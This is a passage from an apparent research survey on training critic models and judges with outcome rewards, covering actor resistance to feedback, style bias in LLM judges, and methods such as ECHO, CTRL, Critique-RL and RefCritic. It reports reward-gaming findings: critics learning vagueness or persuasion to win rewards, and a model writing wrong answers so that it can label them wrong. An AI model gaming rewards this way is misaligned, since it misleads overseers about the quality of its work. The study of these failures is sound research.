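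The evidence on confidence is mixed. Jiang and colleagues list overconfidence among the causes they rule out in one version of the paper, but report in the conference abstract that confidence predicts resistance. The average probability that a model gave to the words of its first answer predicted later improvement poorly. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely the final answers vary over 50 samples, predicted it better. Feedback brought almost no improvement where the answers hardly varied, and fixed 40% to 80% of the errors where they varied a lot. But the actor had already seen feedback when it produced those samples. An actor that still gives the same wrong answer in nearly all of them is already resisting, so semantic entropy partly measures the resistance it is supposed to explain.

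Having the wrong answer in the prompt may be another cause. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that call software tools, and found that all of them were more likely to write a failed call again when the prompt included that call and its error message. When the models chose the most probable word at each step, they produced the exact failed call on 19% of items, compared with none before it was added to the prompt. Most of the effect came from the text of the call, and little from the error message. Jiang and colleagues' actors also had all their failed answers in their prompts, but nobody has shown that larger models solving mathematics problems are affected in the same way.

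Newer actors have the problem too, but training can reduce it. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still left many hard problems unsolved after several turns of feedback from a critic that had the solution. They then used reinforcement learning on whole conversations, rewarding the actor if it reached the right answer within the turn limit. This training brought Gemini 2.5 Flash almost level with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on difficult mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers improved a smaller model's first attempts just as much, but only training on conversations produced a gain that grew with each turn of feedback.

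### How resistance distorts an outcome reward

Suppose the initial answer is wrong and the critic earns a point if the revised answer is right. Let u be the probability that the actor carries out the critique, g the probability of a right answer if it does, and b the probability of a right answer if it doesn't. The critique's average reward is

u × g + (1 − u) × b

The numbers in this example are invented. An accurate critique identifies the error, and following it would give the right answer 90% of the time, but the actor follows it only 10% of the time. A vague critique recommends starting again with another method. The actor does this 90% of the time and is right in 40% of those cases. If the actor is right 20% of the time when it doesn't follow a critique (b = 0.2), the accurate critique earns an average reward of 0.27 and the vague one 0.38, so an outcome reward trains the critic to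 be vague. If the actor followed the accurate critique 80% of the time, that critique's average reward would rise to 0.76.

If the actor ignored all critiques equally, true and false ones would each earn 0.2, so the reward would push the critic neither toward accuracy nor away from it. It is worse if the actor ignores some critiques more than others, because the critic is then rewarded for whatever the actor accepts, whether or not it is true. If actors resist most where they keep giving the same wrong answer, the critic also earns the least for pointing out their most persistent mistakes.

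### Should the critic adapt to the actor?

A critic built to help one actor should arguably learn which feedback that actor will use. An accurate warning that never changes the answer only wastes computation. Models also fail on different questions, so they may need different feedback.

*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this view. Its method, ECHO, trains an actor and a critic together, and rewards the critic for the actor's gain in score after each critique. The tasks include shopping on a simulated website (WebShop) and running experiments in a simulated laboratory (SciWorld). When the critic was frozen, the actor's final score was 83.6 instead of 90.0 on WebShop, and 68.6 instead of 82.9 on SciWorld. The 68.6 is well below the 79.1 that the same actor reached through reinforcement learning without a critic. But the frozen critic apparently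 had no critic training, so these results don't show how much of the benefit came from the critic keeping up with the actor.

ECHO's critiques became more specific as the actor improved. On WebShop, the share offering only general guidance fell from 62% to 9%, while the share identifying a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. This makes sense for a critic that serves a single actor, but a critic trained with a weak actor may keep giving general guidance to a stronger one that could act on a precise correction.

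Accurate warnings that one actor does not use can still help a person judging the answer, or a stronger actor. Klissarov and colleagues trained actors to use feedback better, so a developer who adjusts only the critic may be changing the wrong model.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow all of them, including the wrong ones. Scout would have lost a correct answer about wheat by following a wrong critique. ECHO trains the actor to use critiques that raise its score, which gives it some incentive to be selective. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an outside model, judged whether revised attempts fixed the problem named in the critique. The share that did rose from about 75% early in training to 95% on WebShop and 90% on SciWorld.

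### When the actor would have improved anyway

An outcome reward can also give a critique too much credit. If the actor does better on its next attempt by luck, or because it has another chance to think, even a worthless critique is rewarded. The remedy is to measure how much the actor improves when it tries again without a critique.

Li and colleagues ran this control at three stages of ECHO's training. After an initial attempt at each task, the actor made eight new attempts with critiques and eight without. The table shows the average gain in score over the initial attempt.

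| Environment | Stage of training | Without a critique | With a critique | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Early | 0.81 | 6.54 | 5.73 |
| WebShop | Middle | 0.59 | 5.42 | 4.83 |
| WebShop | Late | 0.23 | 7.54 | 7.31 |
| SciWorld | Early | 0.32 | 2.82 | 2.50 |
| SciWorld | Middle | 0.43 | 3.65 | 3.22 |
| SciWorld | Late | 0.34 | 3.78 | 3.44 |

Between 3% and 12% of the gain appeared without a critique, so nearly all of it came from the critiques. If both columns had shown large gains, the actor wouldn't have needed the critic. If neither had shown a gain, the critiques would have been wrong, unusable or ignored, and someone would have had to check them to find out which.

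This control is lenient. Fresh attempts by an unchanged actor should score about the same on average as its first attempts, so small gains in that column are unsurprising. Direct refinement, which starts from the first answer, would be a tougher comparison. ECHO's critic also sees the official score and the scoring rules, so its advice might help with any task in the same environment. Li and colleagues could have tested this by giving the actor a critique of an unrelated attempt.

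The control measures the critic's average contribution, but it doesn't prevent lucky rewards during training. ECHO bases the reward for each critique on a single revised attempt. With scores from 0 to 1, a critique that takes the actor from s₀ to s₁ earns

ln[(1.1 − s₀) / (1.1 − s₁)]

A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29, while a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05. The formula encourages the critic to look for the last few faults in a good attempt, and removing it lowered the final WebShop score from 90.0 to 86.7. But near the top of the scale, it magnifies lucky gains as much as gains the critique caused. Subtracting the gain the actor makes without a critique wouldn't help, because that gain is the same for all eight critiques of an attempt. Averaging several revised attempts per critique would reduce the luck, but it would add computation to what is already the slowest part of ECHO's training.

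## Judges that overlook the repair when comparing revised answers

A critique can go unrewarded even when the actor uses it well, because the judge may not notice the repair. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how often this happens with user feedback, the short critiques people write in passing when a chatbot gets something wrong.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) took answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o mini write two replacements for each, one with the complaint in its prompt and one from scratch. In one of their two collections of conversations, a reward model that didn't see the complaint preferred the replacement based on it only 19% of the time. Training on such replacements gave mixed results, and Liu, Zhang and Choi concluded that feedback is a noisy signal to learn from. Don-Yehiya and colleagues wanted to explain the earlier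 result and suspected that the problem was the reward model used as the judge.

### Planting an error and checking the repair

To know whether a revision improved an answer, the researchers planted errors in good answers. They started with answers from OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult questions on subjects such as programming, mathematics and logic. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then made four flawed versions of each answer, 2,000 in total, by reversing a cause and its effect, removing a crucial detail, swapping one name or number for another, or inverting a piece of logic.

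In one example, the original answer deletes inactive accounts from a database with the command `DELETE FROM users WHERE status = 'inactive'`. The flawed version stops after "users", so it deletes every account.

Gemini also wrote feedback on each error in the style of a hurried user, naming the mistake and the fix in a sentence or two. An actor, either Gemini 3 Flash or Alibaba's smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised the flawed answer twice, once with this feedback and once with only a general instruction to serve the user better.

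For the fix check, a model then read the feedback and one revised answer and decided whether the revision had dealt with the error. For the revision preference, Gemini 3.1 Pro read the question and both revised answers in random order, without the feedback, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Its instructions listed accuracy first, then helpfulness, clarity and tone.

The team repeated the test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations. They left out complaints that were matters of taste, such as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and later wanted it to be vegan.

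### What the judge preferred

All figures in the table are percentages.

| Answers | Actor | Fixed with feedback | Fixed without | Judge preferred feedback version | Judge preferred other version | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Larger | 95.6 | 86.3 | 27.2 | 37.8 | 35.0 |
| Planted errors | Smaller | 80.8 | 49.2 | 51.2 | 34.3 | 14.5 |
| Real conversations | Larger | 89 | 70 | 32.5 | 55.4 | 12.1 |
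| Real conversations | Smaller | 53 | 26 | 35.0 | 51.8 | 13.2 |

Feedback led to more repairs in every row, yet the judge preferred the version without feedback in three of the four. (For the smaller actor on planted errors, the paper also gives slightly lower fix rates of 77.9% and 42.7%.)

The first row is weaker evidence against the judge than it looks, because the larger actor usually found the planted error unaided. In about nine cases out of ten, the judge therefore had no reason based on that error to favour the feedback version. The other version may also have made other improvements, in which case the judge could fairly prefer it.

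The judge is clearly at fault only when the feedback version fixed the error and the other version didn't. The next table covers those cases.

| Answers | Actor | Cases | Judge chose the repaired answer | Judge chose the unrepaired answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Larger | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted errors | Smaller | 574 | 80.9% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real conversations | Larger | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
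| Real conversations | Smaller | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

With the larger actor, the judge did only slightly better than chance on planted errors and worse than chance on real conversations. In a small trial with a third actor, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, it chose the repaired answer 95.2% of the time. The failure therefore depends heavily on which actor wrote the revisions.

The judge could recognise the errors in an easier comparison. When it compared each original answer with its flawed copy, it chose the original 97% to 99% of the time. Those two texts differed only at the planted error, so the judge had only one place to look. Two separate revisions may differ in dozens of places, and the judge has to work out which one matters.

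### Polish that outweighs a repair

Don-Yehiya and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that judges favour style over substance. They had a model sort the larger actor's revisions by their main improvement. Revisions made with feedback more often improved the facts, completeness or logic, while those made without it more often improved the tone, length or formatting. But the team sorted only cases where the revision made with feedback fixed an error and the other did not, so a difference in content was almost guaranteed. The sorting also describes only the revisions, so it doesn't show what swayed the judge.

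In a second test, the larger actor took its unrepaired revisions and revised them again, either with the feedback or without it, so both versions had two rounds of revision and shared the polish from the first. The judge preferred the version revised without feedback by 57.3% to 28.9%. In the 123 cases where only the version with feedback fixed the error, the judge chose that version 34.2% of the time. However, these errors had survived two revisions without feedback, so they may have been hard to see.

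*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) isolates style more cleanly by testing reward models on right and wrong answers written in several styles. In one example, the right answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong answer changes "superposition" to "entanglement". A reward model scored the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66. When wrong answers had the more attractive style, even a leading reward model of the time picked the right answer in only 46.6% of cases.

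Newer judges vary in how much they favor formatting, length and elaboration. Four of the five models in *Judging the Judges* (2026) preferred answers with markdown formatting, like headings and bullet points, 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did on the same 30 pairs. The fifth, GPT-4o, roughly matched the people. Four judges in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) chose the longer summary in about 74% of decided pairs, though a longer summary may deserve to win if it covers more. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) compared fifteen judges and found a strong preference for elaborate answers in cheap models but none in the most capable ones.

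A developer therefore has to test the particular judge, and reading its explanations may not be enough. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that when researchers added irrelevant details about an answer's origin or date, judge models often changed their verdicts without mentioning those details in their explanations.

### Errors that the judge couldn't have fixed

The second proposed cause is that a model judges worst on questions where it couldn't have improved the answer on its own. To test this on pairs with a known winner, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used cases where the smaller actor had fixed the error only in its revision with feedback. Gemini 3 Flash, the larger actor, was the judge. It chose the repaired answer 87.7% of the time on questions where it had fixed the error without feedback, and 72.2% on questions where it had needed the feedback.

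When the smaller actor judged its own revisions, it chose the repaired answer in 67.6% of cases, compared with about 81% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the larger actor's revisions, Flash and Pro did about equally badly, at 54.4% and 54.6%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this to the two Gemini models being close in ability, so that one tends to miss as a judge the errors the other makes as an actor.

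The two causes probably work together. On questions where Flash had needed feedback, it judged Qwen's revisions correctly 72.2% of the time but its own only 54.4% of the time. A lack of knowledge doesn't easily explain that gap, because Flash had failed to find the error unaided in both cases. Flash's unrepaired revisions were presumably better written than Qwen's, and so more convincing. The comparison is imperfect because the 72.2% excludes any error that Qwen couldn't fix even with feedback.

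In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how strongly models' ability to answer questions is linked to their ability to judge answers. Eleven models judged whether answers were right, one answer at a time. They did better on questions they could answer themselves, but largely because they tended to call answers correct, and most answers to those questions were correct. After the researchers controlled for whether the judged answer was right, the correlation between answering and judging was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never above 0.5.

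The link looks stronger when the judge compares two answers. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) paired a right answer with a wrong one, so a judge couldn't do better by tending to call answers correct. They measured agreement with human experts by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on those it couldn't. Giving it a correct reference answer raised the 0.30 to 0.83, so much of the failure came from missing knowledge.

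### How reliable is the fix check?

The planted-error results depend on the fix check. Human annotators agreed with the check well on planted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly on real conversations (kappa 0.24). A real user may write only that an answer is wrong, and then there is nothing for the check to verify.

The poor agreement casts particular doubt on the 34% figure. With the larger actor, the judge chose the feedback version in 32.5% of all real conversations and in 34.0% of those where, according to the check, only that version had dealt with the complaint. Either the judge overlooked the repairs or the check's labels were close to random. With the smaller actor, the judge chose the feedback version in 35% of all real conversations and 54% of that subset, so the labels were at least somewhat informative for that actor.

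Even on planted errors, a few mistakes by the check could matter, because they would be concentrated in the 205 cases. If the check wrongly failed 3% of the sound revisions that the larger actor wrote without feedback, about 50 of the 205 cases would be false alarms, where both versions had fixed the error. Outside the 205 cases, the judge chose the feedback version about 24% of the time. If it did the same on the false alarms, it would have been right in about 65% of the genuine cases, which is still poor but clearly better than chance.

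The team did not check the judge's verdicts by hand beyond a small sample, which people also struggled to assess because the answers were long and covered many specialised subjects. The annotators also couldn't rule out that a revision had repaired one error and introduced another. Some planted errors did no real harm, though 92% of the 64 that annotators examined clearly made the answer wrong.

The study also compares feedback with no feedback, whereas training a critic involves comparing one critique with another. It comes closest to this in a test of weaker feedback, where the smaller actor fixed 59.5% of errors when told only that the answer was wrong, 65.9% when told what the problem was, and 80.8% when also given the fix. Checking whether the error was fixed would therefore rank more informative feedback higher. The team didn't ask the pairwise judge to compare the resulting revisions.

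### What a critic might learn from these verdicts

Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a critic, so the likely effect on training is an inference. Suppose one critique points out that the database command has lost its condition, and another asks for clearer headings and a friendlier introduction. The first leads to a fix of a few words, while the second produces a page that looks better but still includes the command that would delete every account. If the judge treats the second revision as it treated the unaided revisions in the study, the critique that exposed the hidden error can lose.

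The harm depends on how often judges overlook the repair. If ties are split evenly, the repaired answer would win 58% of the larger actor's planted-error cases and 82% of the smaller actor's, so the labels would still favour the repair on average. But on real conversations with the larger actor, it would win 36%. If that figure is accurate, training would teach the critic to ask for polish.

Judges might be especially likely to undervalue the most useful critiques. A critique helps most when it identifies an error the actor would have missed, and a judge of similar ability is likely to miss that error too. The smaller actor's results suggest that using a judge much stronger than the actor helps, but a developer training the strongest available model has no such judge.

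Comparing each revision with the initial answer, as Yu and colleagues did, might help the judge notice a repair of a few words, which should stand out against otherwise identical text as the planted errors did. But the polished revision would probably beat the initial answer too, so both critiques could have similarly high utility.

Training on revision preferences made Yu and colleagues' critics better at correcting answers, but the gains were clearest in mathematics, where the judge had a reference solution and didn't have to find the errors unaided.

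### Showing the judge the critique

An obvious remedy is to give the judge the critique along with the revisions, so that it can check for the specific repair. The fix check already does this, and its agreement with people on planted errors suggests that a model can recognise a repair when given accurate feedback about what the repair should be.

Liu, Zhang and Choi found that replacement answers based on a user's complaint won 19% of comparisons when their reward model was not shown the complaint and 48% when it was. The complaint may have helped the reward model detect repairs it had missed. The model may also have rewarded the replacements for doing what the user asked, whether or not the complaint was justified.

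In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, Llama 4 Scout kept its answer about wheat despite mistaken feedback. If it had changed its answer, a judge who read that feedback might have wrongly counted the new answer as a repair.

Plausible errors in the material judges receive can mislead them. Krumdick and colleagues edited reference answers so that they looked right but reached the wrong conclusion. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average agreement with experts was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with an edited one. A reference answer to an unrelated question did not cause a similar drop.

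Kim and Khashabi (2025) found in *Challenging the Evaluator* that models were more likely to accept a user's objection when it included detailed reasoning, even if the reasoning led to a wrong conclusion. A critic rewarded by a judge that reads its critiques could therefore learn to persuade the judge instead of helping the actor.

The opposite failure also occurs. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges often disregard a reference that conflicts with what they already believe. If they treat critiques the same way, a judge might dismiss an accurate critique for the same reason it overlooked the error.

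It may be safer to give the judge the evidence behind the critique. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, access to the source of an answer raised three judges' balanced accuracy from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795, where 0.5 is chance. Paying 10 to 17 times as much for a better judge didn't make up for a missing source. But the evidence has to suit the task. When judges of news summaries had the original article, adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the precision gained from the article, apparently because an article can have many good summaries.

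Evidence of a planted error is easy to supply because someone knows what changed, as with the inserted bugs that helped CriticGPT's raters. For an ordinary answer, the critique is often the only account of what is wrong. In that case, a developer could show the judge both critiques next to both revisions, without saying which critique led to which revision. Kim and Khashabi found that models were less likely to endorse a user's objection when shown both sides at once than when the objection came as a reply. Their experiments didn't involve critics or revised answers, so whether this arrangement would protect a critic's training is untested.

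## Critics rewarded only for corrected answers: Critique-RL

Tests can check a program, and an answer key can check the answer to a school mathematics problem. On such tasks a developer can score revised answers without a judge, so polished wording can't raise the score and a correct repair can't be overlooked. Critics trained on this outcome reward alone can still remain poor at discrimination, or telling right initial answers from wrong ones, even though the reward looks like the cleanest one possible.

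### Rewarding a critique when the code passes

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic for competitive programming this way in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, and called the method CTRL. The critic and the actor both started as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, and only the critic was trained. The critic reads a problem and the actor's program, but not the test results, then writes an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict of correct or incorrect. The actor revises the program once, and the critic gets a reward of 1 if the new version passes every test and 0 otherwise.

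The critic first learned from example critiques that the same model had written with the test results in its prompt. During reinforcement learning, it then wrote eight critiques of each program, and the training algorithm compared each critique's reward with the average of the eight. If three critiques led to passing programs, training made those three more probable and the other five less probable. If all eight succeeded or all eight failed, the critic learned nothing from that program.

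On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, 7.9% of the initial programs passed. After one revision, 8.4% passed with the critic trained only on the examples, and 11.8% passed with the same critic after reinforcement learning. Nearly two thirds of the gain from 8.4% to 11.8% came from breaking fewer correct programs, and the rest came from repairing more faulty ones.

Reinforcement learning barely improved the critic's verdicts. Xie and colleagues scored them with F1, which combines the share of programs of a given kind that the critic identifies with how often those identifications are right, and averaged the scores for passing and failing programs. The examples raised this average from 61.2 to 68.6, and reinforcement learning added only half a point. The published table lists 93.2 for passing programs and 45.0 for failing ones, but these labels are almost certainly swapped. When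 only 8% of programs pass, a critic can't score 93.2 on those and only 45.0 on the rest. Once the labels are corrected, the scores show that reinforcement learning made the critic somewhat better at recognising correct programs and slightly worse at recognising faulty ones.

### Three outcome rewards, two of them equivalent

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) found the same kind of trade-off in mathematics and traced it to the reward. The team paired a critic with a frozen actor that they had already taught to follow critiques. Both were versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, and the problems came from GSM8K. The team tried three rewards, each based on whether the initial and revised answers were right.

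| Reward | Wrong answer repaired | Right answer kept | Right answer lost | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the revision | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in correctness | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Weighted | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The correctness and change rewards look different, but they teach the critic the same thing on average. If s₀ is 1 for a right initial answer and 0 for a wrong one, the change reward is simply the correctness reward minus s₀. The initial answer exists before the critic writes a word, so no critique can affect s₀. In reinforcement learning, the expected gradient (the average direction in which training pushes the critic) is the average of the reward times ∇log π(c), where π(c) is the probability of critique c. Subtracting s₀ from every reward therefore changes the expected gradient by −s₀ times

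Σ π(c) ∇log π(c) = Σ ∇π(c) = ∇1 = 0

The sum is zero because the probabilities of all possible critiques add up to 1, so training can raise some only by lowering others. The training signal therefore depends on the difference in reward between success and failure for a given initial answer. Under both rewards, that difference is 1 whether the initial answer is right or wrong. Under the weighted reward, it is still 1 for wrong answers but only 0.2 for right ones.

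The correctness and change rewards made the critics too cautious, so the actor lost fewer right answers but didn't repair many more wrong ones. The weighted reward made the critic too aggressive, so the actor repaired more wrong answers but kept losing right ones. Under all three rewards, the critic got better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

An invented example shows how the reward can lead a critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones to favor either approval or change. Suppose the critic can approve an answer, which the actor then keeps, or urge a change. When it urges a change, a right answer stays right half the time, and the actor fixes a wrong one 20% of the time. If the answer is right with probability q, approving it earns q on average under the correctness reward, while urging a change earns 0.5q + 0.2(1 − q). Urging a change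 is better only when q is below 0.29, so the critic should approve any answer unless it is at least 71% sure that the answer is wrong. Under the weighted reward, approving earns 0.2q and urging a change earns 0.1q + 0.2(1 − q). The threshold rises to 0.67, so the critic should urge a change whenever the answer has more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

With good discrimination, q would usually be close to 0 or 1 and the threshold would hardly matter. An outcome reward favours good discrimination in principle, but only weakly, because it depends on how the actor responds to the critique. A critic that correctly flags a wrong answer gets no reward if the actor can't fix it, and one that wrongly flags a right answer still gets the reward if the actor ignores it.

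The weights can also favour protecting right answers, as in *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which trained an actor to handle criticism. The actor answered a science question, received a stock comment that challenged, queried or supported the answer, and then answered again. Its reward was 1.0 for repairing a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1.0 for abandoning a right answer. Ending with a right answer rather than a wrong one therefore raised the reward by 1.6 if the first answer was right and by 1.1 if it was wrong. Averaged over three benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy after the comment rose from 38.2% to 51.5%. The full system also included a separate model that settled on the final answer, so the reward doesn't account for all of that gain.

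### Rewarding the verdict first

Xi and colleagues kept the correctness reward and trained discrimination separately. In the first of two stages, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the initial answer is right and 0 if it isn't, and revisions play no part. In the second stage, the critic earns

(1 if the revised answer is right) + β₁ × (1 if the verdict is right)

minus a penalty for drifting too far from the critic that the first stage produced. The paper gives β₁ as 0.2 in its main text and 0.9 in an appendix, so it is unclear whether the verdict counted for a little or for almost as much as the revision.

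The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH and on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. Accuracy is the percentage of revised answers that were right, and discrimination is the percentage of verdicts that were right. The CTRL critic here is the team's own small mathematics version, trained with an outcome reward alone.

| Critic | MATH accuracy | MATH discrimination | AQuA accuracy | AQuA discrimination |
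|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial answers) | 36.9 | – | 50.0 | – |
| Examples only | 44.2 | 66.5 | 46.5 | 62.0 |
| CTRL | 46.1 | 69.3 | 53.5 | 62.2 |
| Critique-RL | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |
| Without the first stage | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| Without the second stage | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 | 68.2 |
| Second stage without verdict reward or drift penalty | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 61.6 |
| Second stage with the change reward | 48.2 | 82.6 | 53.9 | 68.4 |
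| Second stage with the weighted reward | 47.7 | 82.0 | 54.7 | 68.4 |

On MATH, 63.1% of the initial answers were wrong, so a critic could score 63.1% on discrimination by calling every answer wrong. CTRL scored 69.3%, only six points above that baseline, while Critique-RL scored 82.8%, which reflects real skill at judging answers. Critique-RL's lead over CTRL was much smaller in the actor's accuracy, at 2.5 points. A critic trained on verdicts alone, without the second stage, helped the actor about as much as CTRL did.

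The ablations also show that the outcome reward made the critic worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. After the first stage, its verdicts on AQuA were right 68.2% of the time. When the second stage rewarded only the revision, with no drift penalty, accuracy fell to 61.6%, which was lower than before any reinforcement learning.

The accuracy differences are harder to interpret. The correctness and change rewards have the same expected gradient, so chance is a better explanation for the correctness reward's higher accuracy than the one Xi and colleagues suggest, that it matches the final measure of success more closely. The gap between the two, 0.4 points on MATH and 2.8 on AQuA, roughly indicates how much results vary between training runs. By that standard, the second stage clearly helped on MATH, where removing it lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. The AQuA scores fit a test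 of about 254 questions, so 2.8 points is seven questions, and the accuracy differences among the ablations there are weak evidence of real effects.

The outcome-trained critic's verdicts were even worse with other actors. When a 7-billion-parameter version of the CTRL critic reviewed a 72-billion-parameter actor's answers to TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions, 21.1% of its verdicts were right. The actor had answered 21.4% of the questions correctly, so the critic was apparently approving almost every answer. Critique-RL's verdicts were right 46.6% of the time, but calling every answer wrong would have been right nearly 79% of the time.

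### Correct verdicts with bad reasons

The verdict reward checks only the critic's conclusion, so it has the loophole that DeepSeek designed meta-verification to close. Critique-RL has no equivalent step.

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) show that a critic's verdicts can become much more accurate with almost no improvement in the actor's revised answers. They trained a 14-billion-parameter critic only on example critiques with correct verdicts. On problems from AIME 2025, training raised the accuracy of its verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the actor's accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critic often reached the right verdict through flawed reasoning, or pointed to an error without giving useful advice on how to fix it. The 80.6% may also overstate the critic's ability, because calling every answer wrong would score about 86% if the tested answers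 were right as rarely as the actor's usually are.

Reinforcement learning on verdicts raised accuracy after revision to 18.5%. Further training on verdicts alone raised it to 19.6%, while further training that also rewarded successful revisions raised it to 21.2%. Tang and colleagues saw similar gains on two other sets of mathematics problems. With a stronger base model, though, adding the revision reward raised accuracy slightly on one set and lowered it slightly on the other two.

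In that experiment, the revision reward covered what the verdict reward didn't measure. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) treats the revision reward as a way to remove noise. Its model learns to answer questions and to critique answers at the same time. The model writes several answers to each question, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and then several critiques of selected answers, a step called second-order rollout. A critique with a correct verdict earns 0.7. Since half the selected answers are right and half are wrong, a model that guesses verdicts earns this reward half the time, however bad its explanations are.

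Yang and colleagues have the model revise the answer using the critique, to separate good explanations from lucky guesses. If the revised answer is right, the critique receives an additional reward of 0.7 if its verdict was "wrong" and 0.1 if it was "correct".

| Initial answer | Verdict | Revised answer | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0.7 |
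| Right | Correct | Right | 0.8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 0.7 |
| Wrong | Correct | Right | 0.1 |

A correct verdict that leads to a repair now gets twice the reward of one that doesn't. With just one revision per critique, the extra reward improved both the model's answers and its verdicts. But a critic that calls a right answer wrong still gets 0.7 if the answer is right after revision, barely less than the 0.8 for approving it. RefCritic avoids this by rewarding a revision only when the initial answer was wrong and the critic said so.

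A verdict reward is also easy to exploit when the critic controls the answers it reviews. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues rewarded only the critiques while the same model kept writing new answers. The model seems to have learned to give wrong answers and then label every answer as wrong. Using answers collected in advance prevented this.

For code, tests can check part of a critique's explanation. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains a critic to predict whether a program will pass and, if not, how it will fail, such as by timing out or returning the wrong value. The error report from the tests supplies the correct label. This penalises a critique that blames slow code for a wrong result, but different bugs can cause the same type of failure, so the critic can still name the right type and blame the wrong line.

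Rewarding more of the text creates new loopholes. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge model for covering the points in human critiques, it wrote far too many points. They switched to a score that also penalised extra points, but after long training the model began repeating identical critiques.

### Wrong critiques followed by lucky retries

As with ECHO, the critic can receive a reward for a critique that blames a correct step if the retry reaches the right answer by luck. Training then makes that false critique more likely.

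Models recover from many errors without any criticism. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen open-weight models up to ten attempts at each problem, stopping at the first right answer. On olympiad mathematics, accuracy rose by an average of 20.7 points when the models retried without feedback, 24.7 when they wrote their own feedback, and 36.9 when each got feedback from the best teacher model for it. Across four kinds of task, retrying alone produced 43% to 56% of the gain from the best teacher. Ten attempts leave more room for luck than the single revision that usually determines a critic's reward, so retrying alone may account for a smaller share of the gain in training.

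Training compares critiques of the same answer with one another, so luck that helps them all equally does no lasting harm. Luck becomes a problem when some critiques make a lucky correction more likely than others do. Some of CTRL's training examples were critiques of this kind. When a program had failed every test, the instructions for writing the example critique recommended briefly asking for a fresh start, which doesn't require identifying any fault.

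After reinforcement learning, CTRL's critiques led to bigger rewrites than the untrained model's critiques of its own code. The average similarity between the original and revised programs was 0.31, compared with 0.48, on a scale where 1 means identical code. Xie and colleagues take this to mean that CTRL is willing to recommend major changes when the code needs them, but repeatedly telling the actor to start over would produce the same pattern. They don't report how often the actor would have succeeded by trying again without a critique. About 5% of the failing programs passed after a CTRL critique. A fresh program passes 7.9% of the time over all problems, and presumably less often on problems the actor has just failed, so we can't tell from these figures whether the revised programs passed because of the critiques or by chance on a second attempt.

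Xi and colleagues checked more directly whether repairs were lucky. They gave GPT-4o the correct solutions and had it assess 600 critiques from their trained critic that had led to a repair. It rated 93.3% of the critiques as high quality and judged the verdict correct in 96.2%. About 40 repairs therefore followed a critique that wasn't high quality, and about 23 followed one with the wrong verdict. This suggests that lucky repairs are uncommon once a critic has learned to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The team didn't run the same check on critics trained with an outcome reward alone, whose repairs are likely to be lucky more often.

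Another of their results suggests that retrying plays a larger role. With a reasoning model as the actor, accuracy on TheoremQA rose from 21.6% to 29.0% after critiques from the CTRL critic, whose verdicts were right only 21.3% of the time. If that critic was again approving nearly everything, most of the improvement must have come from the second attempt. Critique-RL's critic, whose verdicts were right 51.1% of the time, raised the actor's accuracy to only 30.4%.

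Xu and colleagues' results with stock comments support the same point from the actor's side. The comments contained no information about the question, yet the trained actor still corrected some of its answers after reading them. A critic paired with such an actor could earn a good outcome reward by asking "Are you sure?" every time. RefCritic's reward averages the results of eight revisions per critique, which reduces the effect of a single lucky retry, but it would still favor a critique that reliably prompts the actor to reconsider.

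### Critics that hand over the answer

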